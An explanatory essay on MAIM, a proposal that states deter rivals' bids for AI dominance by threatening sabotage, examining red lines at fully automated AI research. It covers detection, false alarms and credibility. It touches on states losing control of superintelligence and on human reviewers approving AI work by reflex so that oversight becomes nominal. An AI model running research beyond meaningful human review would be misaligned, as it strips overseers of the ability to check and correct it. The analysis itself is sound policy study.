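# Declaring which AI projects would provoke sabotage: red lines under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)

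## What MAIM is and what states are asked to declare

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states that compete to build advanced artificial intelligence. Any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed the idea in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They were concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes because the other could still strike back.

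A threat of sabotage can restrain a government only if that government knows about the threat and has some idea what would trigger it. Under the proposal, states would therefore tell each other in advance which AI projects they regard as intolerable. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

### Deterrence and declaratory policy

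Deterring a state means discouraging it from doing something by threatening harmful consequences. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with American policy on Taiwan. The United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack on the island. Its red line, which it leaves implicit, is the start of such an attack, and its threat includes military intervention and severe economic damage.

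The threat works only if Beijing believes that the United States can respond and would do so despite the harm to itself. The expected damage must also outweigh what China would gain from taking Taiwan, and China's leaders must weigh gains against losses, though they needn't be perfectly rational.

According to MIRI, the red line itself must meet three conditions: there must be no way to commit the unwanted act without crossing it, the other side must be able to detect a crossing, and it must be possible to communicate the line clearly. A red line based on an invasion fleet does well on all three, which is one reason military examples make deterrence look easier than it is.

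A state can deter an act in two ways. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion would go badly. Deterrence by punishment means threatening harm beyond that failure, such as economic sanctions after an attack. Drawing on Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, MIRI notes that analysts often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But denial may be too weak to deter unless it makes failure almost certain.

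A nuclear power's declaratory policy is its public statements about when it would, or would not, use nuclear weapons. War plans mostly stay secret, so rivals have to guess how closely the statements match them. China has declared since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will never use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise. Its 2018 nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, as the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Such a statement gives rivals another act to think twice about, without any change to the arsenal itself.

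MAIM would extend declaratory policy to computing projects. This is a big step, because states would be threatening to respond to the building of something, usually by a private company in its own country, rather than to an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the MAIM paper, draws a closer nuclear parallel with the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon.

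### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence would endanger other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. A state that kept control would have superhuman scientists and engineers, and could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could counter them. Hendrycks gave examples in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, a podcast episode from the legal site Lawfare. AI might make the oceans transparent enough to locate nuclear submarines, or yield a missile defence good enough to blunt a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken the nuclear deterrent on which the other great powers rely. If the state lost control of its superintelligence, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

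So rivals such as Russia and China have reason to fear the project whether or not engineers can control the system, since they lose in both cases. Promises wouldn't help much either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use the superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the danger is so clear. The leading country's advantage might stay small (they put China about six months behind the United States at the time), a rival might steal the finished model, and states might protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable. A defender of the paper, replying beneath their article, accepted that the gap between countries is what matters and that a reliably small gap would give less reason for sabotage. But if AI research sped up sharply, a lead of a few months could become an enormous lead in capability. The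 argument therefore relies heavily on intelligence recursion or some similar acceleration, without which it is much harder to maintain that a rival's project threatens a state's survival.

The next premise is that states can disrupt the project. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax and that the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A company or government could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take a long time and divert resources from the race. Critics have strongly questioned whether disruption would do more than delay a project.

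MAIM's proponents infer from states' motives and means that they will threaten sabotage, and don't think this takes unusual foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Wildeford and Delaney reply that the world currently treats training an AI model as a normal, legitimate activity and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. For MAIM to hold, that judgement would have to reverse, and governments would need to be very confident of the danger before they risked a war over it.

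Finally, a rational state that expects sabotage holds back. In the paper's words, states that seek an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion." As Wildeford and Delaney explain for the American case, this tacitly assumes that Washington would rather concede some AI development, probably through a negotiated agreement with China to go slower, than risk war.

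Iskander Rehman of the think tank RAND and his colleagues found a weak point in this step. A state loses its programme whether it halts the work itself or suffers a maiming attack (the paper's term for sabotage of a rival's AI project). If the losses are about equal, the state has little reason not to carry on and hope it is spared. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can be useful even against a rival who carries on. It could steer the rival toward less dangerous methods, force it to spend heavily on protection, and reveal its intentions if it ignored every warning. This claim is more modest than the paper's and easier to defend. They still hold the stronger claim too, because they don't believe a state that expected such a response would in practice pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

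### The escalation ladder

"Sabotage" here covers a wide range of acts, which the paper arranges on an escalation ladder, a list of responses ordered from mildest to most severe. The ladder starts with espionage, which states already practise on each other, then moves up through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities. It ends with wider hostilities, including attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

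MIRI gives two reasons for a state to escalate gradually instead of going straight to whatever would stop the project. Gradual escalation gives the other side a chance to back down, and the attacking state may not know whether milder measures are enough until it has tried them. A government that has already escalated twice is also easier to believe when it threatens the next step.

The lower rungs of the ladder involve sabotaging the AI project itself, which is deterrence by denial because it aims to make the project fail. At the top are attacks on unrelated targets, which are punishment and bring a greater danger of general war. Hendrycks clearly prefers the lower rungs. In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, he called physical strikes "pretty needless". He also wants states to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on a project would do as little harm as possible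 to people nearby. He took that idea from nuclear strategists who argued for aiming missiles at an enemy's military bases rather than its cities.

### What the paper asks states to declare

An escalation ladder shows a rival how a state would respond, but not what would provoke that response. The paper offers noticeably less guidance on what would count as a provocation.

In its section on how to maintain a MAIM regime, *Superintelligence Strategy* makes three requests that bear on declarations. The first is that AI powers clarify the escalation ladder to each other. The second is that each side's readiness to respond be common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it and knows that the other knows. Otherwise a government might mistake a limited act of sabotage for the opening of a war. The third is that states distinguish destabilizing AI projects from acceptable use, so that nobody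 attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services. The paper proposes to do this mainly through inspection. It argues that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand transparency from its rivals, so that it need not depend on spies alone.

Only the request to separate destabilizing projects from acceptable ones concerns where the red line falls, and it leaves that line undefined. The paper's table of hard problems includes defining thresholds and signalling intent, so its authors knew this was unfinished. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, which introduced the paper to a general audience, also omits a list of forbidden projects from its requirements for a stable regime, which are clear escalation protocols, transparency about AI infrastructure and data centres built away from cities.

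An appendix comes closer, naming three "critical capabilities": highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research and development. Hendrycks does not treat these as three equivalent red lines. AI that is expert in virology worries him because terrorists might use it, and he told Frazier and colleagues that superpowers would have reason to cooperate in keeping it from terrorists. He didn't think it would necessarily give superpowers a motive to sabotage each other, though some cyber capabilities might. Automated research was the case he described at length as one that states would not tolerate from each other. It would involve a hundred thousand copies of an AI researcher working around the clock at many times human speed.

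Hendrycks stated an explicit red line only after the paper was published. On 11 April 2025, MIRI wrote that the paper did not define its red line precisely, and cited a recent post of his on X. In it he gave "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as an example of a red line, and predicted that such a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could notice and disrupt it. A reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, whose writer speaks as one of the paper's authors, makes the same point in almost the same words. The writer adds that the section on maintaining MAIM opens with states articulating which sorts of project they would find destabilizing, but neither the first arXiv version of the paper nor the April 2025 revision has such a passage there.

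The position was firmer by September 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM "does specify useful redlines", since the paper presents recursion as a specific activity worth deterring. They now counted multilateral talks to clarify and revise red lines among MAIM's recommendations, and they wanted states to signal which situations would bring more severe sabotage.

The paper only partly sets out the red line. It defines intelligence recursion, distinguishes it from today's AI-assisted research, and treats it as the most likely route to dominance, so a reader could infer that it ought to be off limits. But this falls short of proposing that governments announce they will sabotage any project that attempts it. The declaration as people now discuss it, which names an activity and a graduated response, owes a lot to what Hendrycks wrote in the months after the paper.

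### Forecast or recommendation

It is also unclear whether MAIM is meant to describe how states will behave or how they should, as Wildeford and Delaney complained. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed arguing for MAIM, predicts that it will become "the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility, but within a few lines calls it a framework that someone designed. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, restates the MAIM paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's organisation, promoted MAIM as a programme that policymakers "must put" into action.

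The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney conceded that the paper could have been clearer and suggested how to separate its two claims. The descriptive claim is that AI projects are currently vulnerable to sabotage, and that states have reason to sabotage a rival's project when the rival pulls far ahead or seems about to lose control of its AI. The normative claim is that states should preserve this vulnerability even as the technology changes. It would fade if AI came to need less concentrated computing power or if governments began to fortify their data centres, unless states agreed to preserve it or forced each other to.

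So far, little state behaviour supports the forecast. In March 2025, Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China already thought this way. A month later, MIRI asked why, export controls aside, states were not yet visibly threatening or sabotaging each other's AI projects.

The purpose of a declaration depends on whether states would sabotage dangerous projects without one. If they would, the declaration publishes an existing intention and serves mainly to prevent accidents. If they would not, it has to create the expectation of sabotage almost from nothing, which is hard to do with a statement alone.

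The normative reading also opens MAIM's authors to the charge of advocating attacks. Rehman and his colleagues called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that the threat of sabotage is an attempt to keep some balance of power. They also argue that the race to superintelligence creates the pressure to attack, with or without MAIM, and that escalation ladders, talks and inspections would make that pressure less dangerous. The paper's wording has also shifted toward deterrence. In the summary published with it in March 2025, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while in a revised text they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

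The revision emphasizes the threat of attack over attack itself, and it narrows the targets from competing projects to destabilizing ones. It still has to allow for attacks, because a threat that no government would carry out deters nobody. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, writing that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI on their own.

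## Whether automated AI research can serve as a red line

If a government declared automated AI research off limits, a huge fleet of AIs engineering its own successors would clearly cross the line. More often, the government would have to judge projects that are partly automated, automated on a small scale, or automated with only nominal human approval. The red line is useful only if governments can use it to classify these projects correctly.

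### What counts as a recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines an intelligence recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development", as opposed to today's AI-assisted research. An older term, recursive self-improvement, suggests a single AI rewriting itself, whereas an intelligence recursion involves a population of AIs.

They imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at about 100 times human pace. Ten thousand copies could, on paper, do the work of a million people. They suppose that overall progress would speed up only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, the blogger Linch (2026) explains why the speedup is so much smaller than the headcount. Progress also needs computing power and data, which extra researchers don't supply. Researchers find the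 easiest ideas first, and all the experiments compete for the same chips.

In their conclusion, Hendrycks and his co-authors hope for a slow recursion that several powers supervise together, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits. A declaration should therefore specify that it aims to deter fast recursion run by one state alone, because a ban on all recursion would also prohibit the supervised kind.

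Hendrycks and Khoja preferred automated AI research as a red line to "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) because nobody could say when a project had reached AGI. AI capabilities develop unevenly. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but couldn't reliably count the r's in "strawberry", and AI might automate much of the economy before it can fold clothes. They call AGI a "vacuous" threshold that would not shape a rival's expectations, whereas automated research is at least a specific activity.

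In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis set three conditions for a red line: nobody can commit the unwanted act without crossing it, states can communicate it clearly, and states can monitor it. The first two depend on how the line is defined, and the third depends largely on what foreign intelligence services can detect.

### How near the line is in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, measures progress by how long human testers need for the tasks that models can complete. That time doubled every four months in METR's original data, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that some abilities were still growing exponentially and that the abilities relevant to AI research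 were also getting harder to measure.

Research also involves deciding what to try, and models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

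The most direct evidence comes from inside Anthropic, where a METR team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

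Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project changed their minds largely because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They roughly mean AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Such a system could run a recursion, but a company that had one might still keep people in charge.

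Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts run far ahead of actual work. Comparing task lengths at an 80% success rate, he finds that extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a good reason to distrust the 2027 date. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate for Anthropic, which draws on the company's own records, although much of that evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. A government drafting a declaration now should allow for the line being crossed within a year or so, but should not assume that it will be.

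### Approaching the line in small steps

A state can also approach a forbidden result in steps that are each too small to justify a response, which strategists call salami slicing. MIRI expects this with AI research because the speedup that models give researchers grows smoothly, so no particular week would look like the start of a recursion.

Anthropic has had this trouble with its own threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the company's test for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than, say, more chips.

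In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the same report stated this with less certainty, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

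Even an evaluator with unusual access to a cooperative company could not determine whether the company had crossed a numerical threshold. A rival government would find it harder to judge whether AI research was "fully autonomous", because the phrase specifies no number and the government would have much less access.

The graduated response that Hendrycks and Khoja favour is a sensible but partial answer. States would meet small steps with small responses, so no single step would have to justify a major attack. But leading companies are already automating their research, so states would still have to decide which step warrants the first response, and the definition of recursion doesn't identify one.

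### Capability or activity

MIRI considers moving the line back, from running automated researchers to developing AI that could do the research, but finds several problems with this. Frontier models improve broadly, so a company that wants a better programming model will probably get a better AI researcher too. Developers also can't predict how good the next model will be, even within a narrow field. And a model can become considerably more capable after its main training, through further training or scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. An inspector might therefore clear a model that crosses the line months later without another large training run.

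All of these objections apply to a red line drawn at a capability. Hendrycks and colleagues list autonomous research among their "critical capabilities", which can be read as drawing such a line, but the example of a red line that Hendrycks later gave was a fleet of AIs *doing* the research. If the line is drawn at the activity, a model's general abilities don't matter until somebody uses it to do that research, and companies can go on selling good programming tools.

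A red line at the start of a recursion would give rivals late warning. By then, the developer already has the model, the chips and the software, and starting may take little more than no longer consulting its staff. MIRI calls this the latest point at which a rival could possibly react. A red line at the capability to start a recursion would give more warning, but it would also cover much of the ordinary AI industry.

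### How long a recursion would take

How much the delay matters depends on how fast a recursion moves. MIRI reports that some people think a recursion could plausibly move too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks, though MIRI's essay doesn't give that figure. They reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt".

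The estimates from late 2026 fit a recursion lasting months better than one lasting years. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by Tom Davidson that reaches superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration. Cotra gets a similar result from a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds. In both cases the year starts now, while people still do part of the research, so the fully automated phase would last less than a year. Both are rough extrapolations, and neither supports a recursion of a few days.

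Rivals would have less time to respond than the whole recursion takes, because the leader's advantage could become decisive before superintelligence arrives. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, Wildeford and Delaney's estimate of the American lead over China in 2025, and recursion makes its progress ten times faster. After one month, the leader has made ten months of ordinary progress and the rival one, so the gap is fifteen months. After three months, the gap is thirty-three months. The rival would have to notice, decide and act within weeks, or a few months at most. That might be enough time for sabotage prepared long beforehand, but it is very little for a graduated escalation that pauses at each stage to let the other side back down.

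A slower recursion would leave more time, but it would also threaten rivals less and give them a weaker reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to serve as the red line. If so, they argue, their proposed inspections could support earlier lines with wider margins. This fallback depends on inspections that states have not yet agreed to.

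### Three borderline projects

A company where AIs write nearly all the code and people choose the experiments is doing AI-assisted research by the paper's definition, so its work is permitted. Anthropic may not be far from this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the company's data, which has Claude leading its internal research by mid-2027 and so implies that people lead it today. The classification is clear but not very reassuring, because METR's estimated doubling of pace happened with people still involved, and further acceleration of that kind could build a large lead without crossing the red line. Companies also have a reason to stay within the permitted category as long as models remain weak at choosing research directions.

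If people approve every step without reading what they approve, the research is formally not autonomous. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of the same problem in military command, where a "human in the loop" may end up clicking "accept" by reflex. They also point out that thorough human review would hold a recursion to human speed, which suggests a practical test of whether a company has enough reviewers for the work its AIs produce. If 10,000 AIs each finish one experiment a day, and each experiment takes ten minutes to review, the company needs more than 200 people reviewing full-time for eight hours a day. A company with a dozen reviewers can't be reviewing most of the work, even if its procedures require it. But the definition doesn't include this test, so a government could deny in good faith that its project had crossed the line.

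A fully autonomous loop on a small cluster has the opposite problem, because it meets the definition but would hardly upset the balance of power. No human takes part, but the loop might consist of only a few dozen AIs experimenting on small models, with too few chips to run many experiments. A state would look absurd if it sabotaged such a project, but ignoring it would show that the state didn't mean its declaration literally. Hendrycks's example specifies "thousands of AIs", which helps, though the number of copies doesn't measure how fast or capable each one is. A small project could also be dangerous, because a discovery made on a small cluster might work on a large one.

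As worded, the line fails MIRI's first condition, because a state could gain a dangerous lead while people were still nominally or even genuinely involved in the research. It does better on clear communication, because the central case is easy to describe and hard to confuse with a chatbot service. A more accurate declaration would refer to AI research done at large scale, too fast for people to review, and without the agreement of other powers. Each part is a matter of degree, so states would still have to argue about particular projects.

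### Earlier lines

MIRI would rather draw the line well before automated research, at the fabrication of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centres. Both are physical and hard to hide. A large recursion needs chips, so these lines also come closer to meeting the condition that nobody can reach the forbidden result without crossing them. MIRI accepts that drawing the line this early would delay some of AI's benefits.

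The delay would be considerable. A red line at chip fabrication would threaten an industry that supplies hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories, and it would do nothing about the chips already in use. It would also conflict with the rest of MAIM's programme, because Hendrycks and colleagues urge Western states to build advanced chip factories at home. They also ask states to spare consumer services, which would be difficult with a line at concentrated computing power because the same data centre can run consumer services or automated research.

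A limit on the computing power used to train a single model looks more precise. Hendrycks and colleagues describe computing power as the dominant factor in AI performance, citing a correlation of over 95% with scores on standard benchmarks. But METR's work at Anthropic gives reason to doubt that such a limit would make a good threshold. Lorica writes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the company's acceleration. A project can therefore speed up without a matching jump in computing power, and a limit on training would miss the change.

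A fixed threshold would also go out of date as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a limit set today would be eight times too high after three years. States would have to keep lowering it, which would require knowing about advances that companies keep secret. METR reports that Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

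These objections apply less strongly to a limit on the total computing power available to one project, because a fleet of automated researchers would need a great deal of it to run and to conduct experiments. This limit seems the most promising of the earlier lines. It would still need revising as algorithms improved, along with some way to distinguish research from ordinary service to users.

States might instead draw the line at a level of cyber ability, such as the ability to disable a rival's nuclear arsenal. Military leaders would easily understand that danger. But developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, so a company could cross this line by accident. Armed forces also want this ability for themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues give as an argument against voluntary moratoriums. They recommend that states expand their own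 means of cyberattack against AI projects, so a government would be forbidding its rival something close to the tool it planned to use to enforce the ban.

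## Whether a crossing could be seen and the threat believed

Wherever states draw a red line, it deters only if a rival can tell when a project crosses it and the government behind the project expects a response. Critics of MAIM doubt that either condition would be met.

### What a rival could see

Jason Ross Arnold describes the detection problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Governments would mainly watch computing power, chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks these are unreliable guides to how close a project is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much and are harder to spot from abroad. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that cost considerably less to develop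 than leading American models. It surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, although the United States had followed Chinese AI closely for years.

Arnold also worries that progress could come too fast to observe, and that the work is spread over many companies and sites, including at least a dozen frontier laboratories in the United States. Spying is also risky. Botched missions nearly caused dangerous escalations in the Cold War, and a spy who can check how far a rival has got may also be able to steal its work. Governments may spread false information to seem further behind than they are, so that rivals leave them alone.

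A red line at automated research removes some of this difficulty, because a government only has to find out what a particular fleet of chips is doing, rather than measure general progress toward superintelligence. But a data centre full of automated researchers could look much the same from outside as one that serves customers. To confirm that the line had been crossed, a government would probably need a source inside the company or access to its computers.

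China may find it easier to see a crossing than the United States would. Arnold describes security at Western laboratories as "shockingly lax", while leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. American analysts get some help from Chinese companies that publish their models openly, but on balance China looks better placed to enforce a red line against the United States than the other way round.

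Even a government that spied successfully on a rival's AI project would have to guess at the project's consequences. Delaney points out that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than tracking its development. He also thinks influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Chinese spies might therefore discover an intelligence recursion and fail to persuade anyone in Beijing that it mattered.

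### The circularity objection

The MAIM paper's main remedy for poor visibility is inspections, which states are supposed to obtain by threatening sabotage. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis objects that this is circular. A threat to sabotage a recursion has little force unless the state making it can tell when one has begun, which requires the inspections that the threat was meant to obtain.

One solution Abecassis considers is to threaten something other than the dangerous project. A state could attack ordinary AI projects, or targets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in. He notes that this appears to be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist blackmail. Anything a state disclosed under such pressure would also need very careful checking. This approach would punish a rival before anyone had shown that it had crossed a line.

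Hendrycks and Khoja offer a better solution, which is to start with espionage. A well-resourced state can already obtain information from most AI companies, so it could make a rough threat without any inspections. They write that deterrence "can begin with nations' unilateral capabilities" and later develop into international verification, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspection of data centres. States won't hurry to build such a system without a strong reason, but Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat of sabotage would give them one. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article took a similar view, conceding that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence but expecting this to become a real problem only later.

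This resolves the circularity, but only if inspections begin before companies shut the spies out. Delaney notes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should therefore want AI companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor their work. Governments are unlikely to want this, since the same weakness would let a rival steal the model.

The think tank CNAS (2026) judges that the prospects for talks have improved since May 2026, when the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. This is still far from allowing foreign inspectors into data centres.

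### False alarms

Until inspectors arrive, governments will have to act on partial evidence, and they can see a threat that isn't there or miss a real one. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, but the chips are for a national cloud computing service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China gets superintelligence first.

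Even good intelligence can produce more false alarms than real ones if recursions are rare. In an invented example, a government suspects 1,000 projects, of which 50 are recursions. Its intelligence services correctly flag 45 of the 50 (90%) and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950 (10%). Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about 32%, are real, and the services miss five recursions.

A second source would help a lot if it was as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. Both would flag about 40 real recursions and 10 false ones, so roughly 80% of their joint alarms would be real. This is a good argument for inspections. But two sources that both respond to the same large purchase of chips are not independent. A government that waited for both would also miss about ten recursions instead of five.

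A 32% chance that a project is a real recursion would justify more spying or a blunt diplomatic question. Most people would say it doesn't justify a missile, but a government that accepts the case for MAIM might disagree. At 32%, attacking has the lower expected harm if missing a real recursion would be more than about twice as bad as attacking an innocent project (0.68 ÷ 0.32 ≈ 2.1). Missing a threat to the state's survival would easily be more than twice as bad as a mistaken but limited cyberattack, but it may not be twice as bad as a mistake that could start a nuclear war. So the high stakes that motivate a government to carry out its threat also lower the standard of evidence it will accept.

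### Capability, will and retaliation

Rehman and his RAND colleagues Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published their critique of MAIM in March 2025, within weeks of the original paper. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the critique's main points. The first is that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The second is that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold.

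The figure of hundreds of targets applies to an attack on a country's whole AI industry. Stopping one recursion might mean hitting far fewer, since a recursion would need a large concentration of chips. Keeping the project stopped is harder because, as MIRI observes, developers can go back to an earlier version of a damaged model and carry on. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis watched, players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it. He admits the sample is small, and the results of such exercises depend heavily on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

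Wildeford and Delaney assess MAIM's credibility by comparing it with nuclear deterrence, which they think works because of seven features. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive to strike back, and they would get through. The weapons are very hard to lose control of, and all governments understand the situation. For AI, Wildeford and Delaney find no clear red line, no assured visibility, no easy attribution and no shared understanding. They are unsure whether the means to strike back would survive, get through and stay under control.

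Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Under MAIM, states threaten to disrupt a project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. The state that threatens sabotage therefore doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Nor does anyone need to know who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects to lose its project has reason to hold back whoever the saboteur is.

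They are right about surviving weapons, but preemption needs a recognisable trigger and good visibility at least as much as retaliation does. Their reply also ignores the possibility that the victim retaliates. If China attacked an American data centre, the United States could strike back, and its 2018 nuclear posture left open a nuclear response even to a cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The defender who commented beneath their article accepted that a state could protect its AI projects by threatening all-out retaliation, and called this plausible but destabilizing.

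Covert sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation, but it may also fail as a warning. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited attacks to signal that a line has been crossed. If nobody knows who was responsible, the targeted company might blame its own engineers for the failure, or its government might suspect the wrong country.

Delaney's later review of the debate estimates the probabilities behind these doubts for a case in which China threatens sabotage and the United States is racing to build superintelligence. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect the Communist Party to fall, or the country to stop being a great power, if the United States alone develops superintelligence. One reason China might not expect this is that even superintelligence might fail to disable all of its nuclear weapons, which could leave dozens of warheads for a counterattack.

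If China does expect ruin, he gives a 60% chance that it uses sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months. He finds the case for attacking strong, but thinks Chinese leaders and institutions would find it hard to start unless the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He thinks Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance, though Washington might think China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them.

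Multiplying the three figures gives MAIM about a 25% chance of working as forecast. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the second depends partly on the third, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. But a forecast can be unlikely even when each step in it is more likely than not.

### What it would take to hold a state back

A believable threat still has to outweigh the prize. Let V be what a finished project is worth to a state, S what holding back is worth, and F what the state is left with if it carries on and suffers sabotage. If p is the chance of sabotage, carrying on is worth (1 − p)V + pF on average. A state that goes by averages will hold back only if S is at least that much, which works out as:

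p ≥ (V − S) / (V − F)

The values in this table are made up, but they show how much the answer depends on S and F.

| Situation | V | S | F | Chance of sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back costs as much as being sabotaged | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Sabotage brings further harm | 100 | 0 | −100 | 50% |
| Holding back brings some benefit | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Sabotage only delays the project | 100 | 0 | 60 | No chance is high enough |
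| A slower, permitted method is available | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30% |

The first row shows the RAND objection in numbers. If a state loses as much by holding back as by being sabotaged, only certain sabotage would hold it back. The fourth row is worse for MAIM, because if a sabotaged project finishes late but keeps most of its value, the state does better to carry on than to give up, even when an attack is certain. Delay could do the state much more harm than this row assumes if it let a rival catch up.

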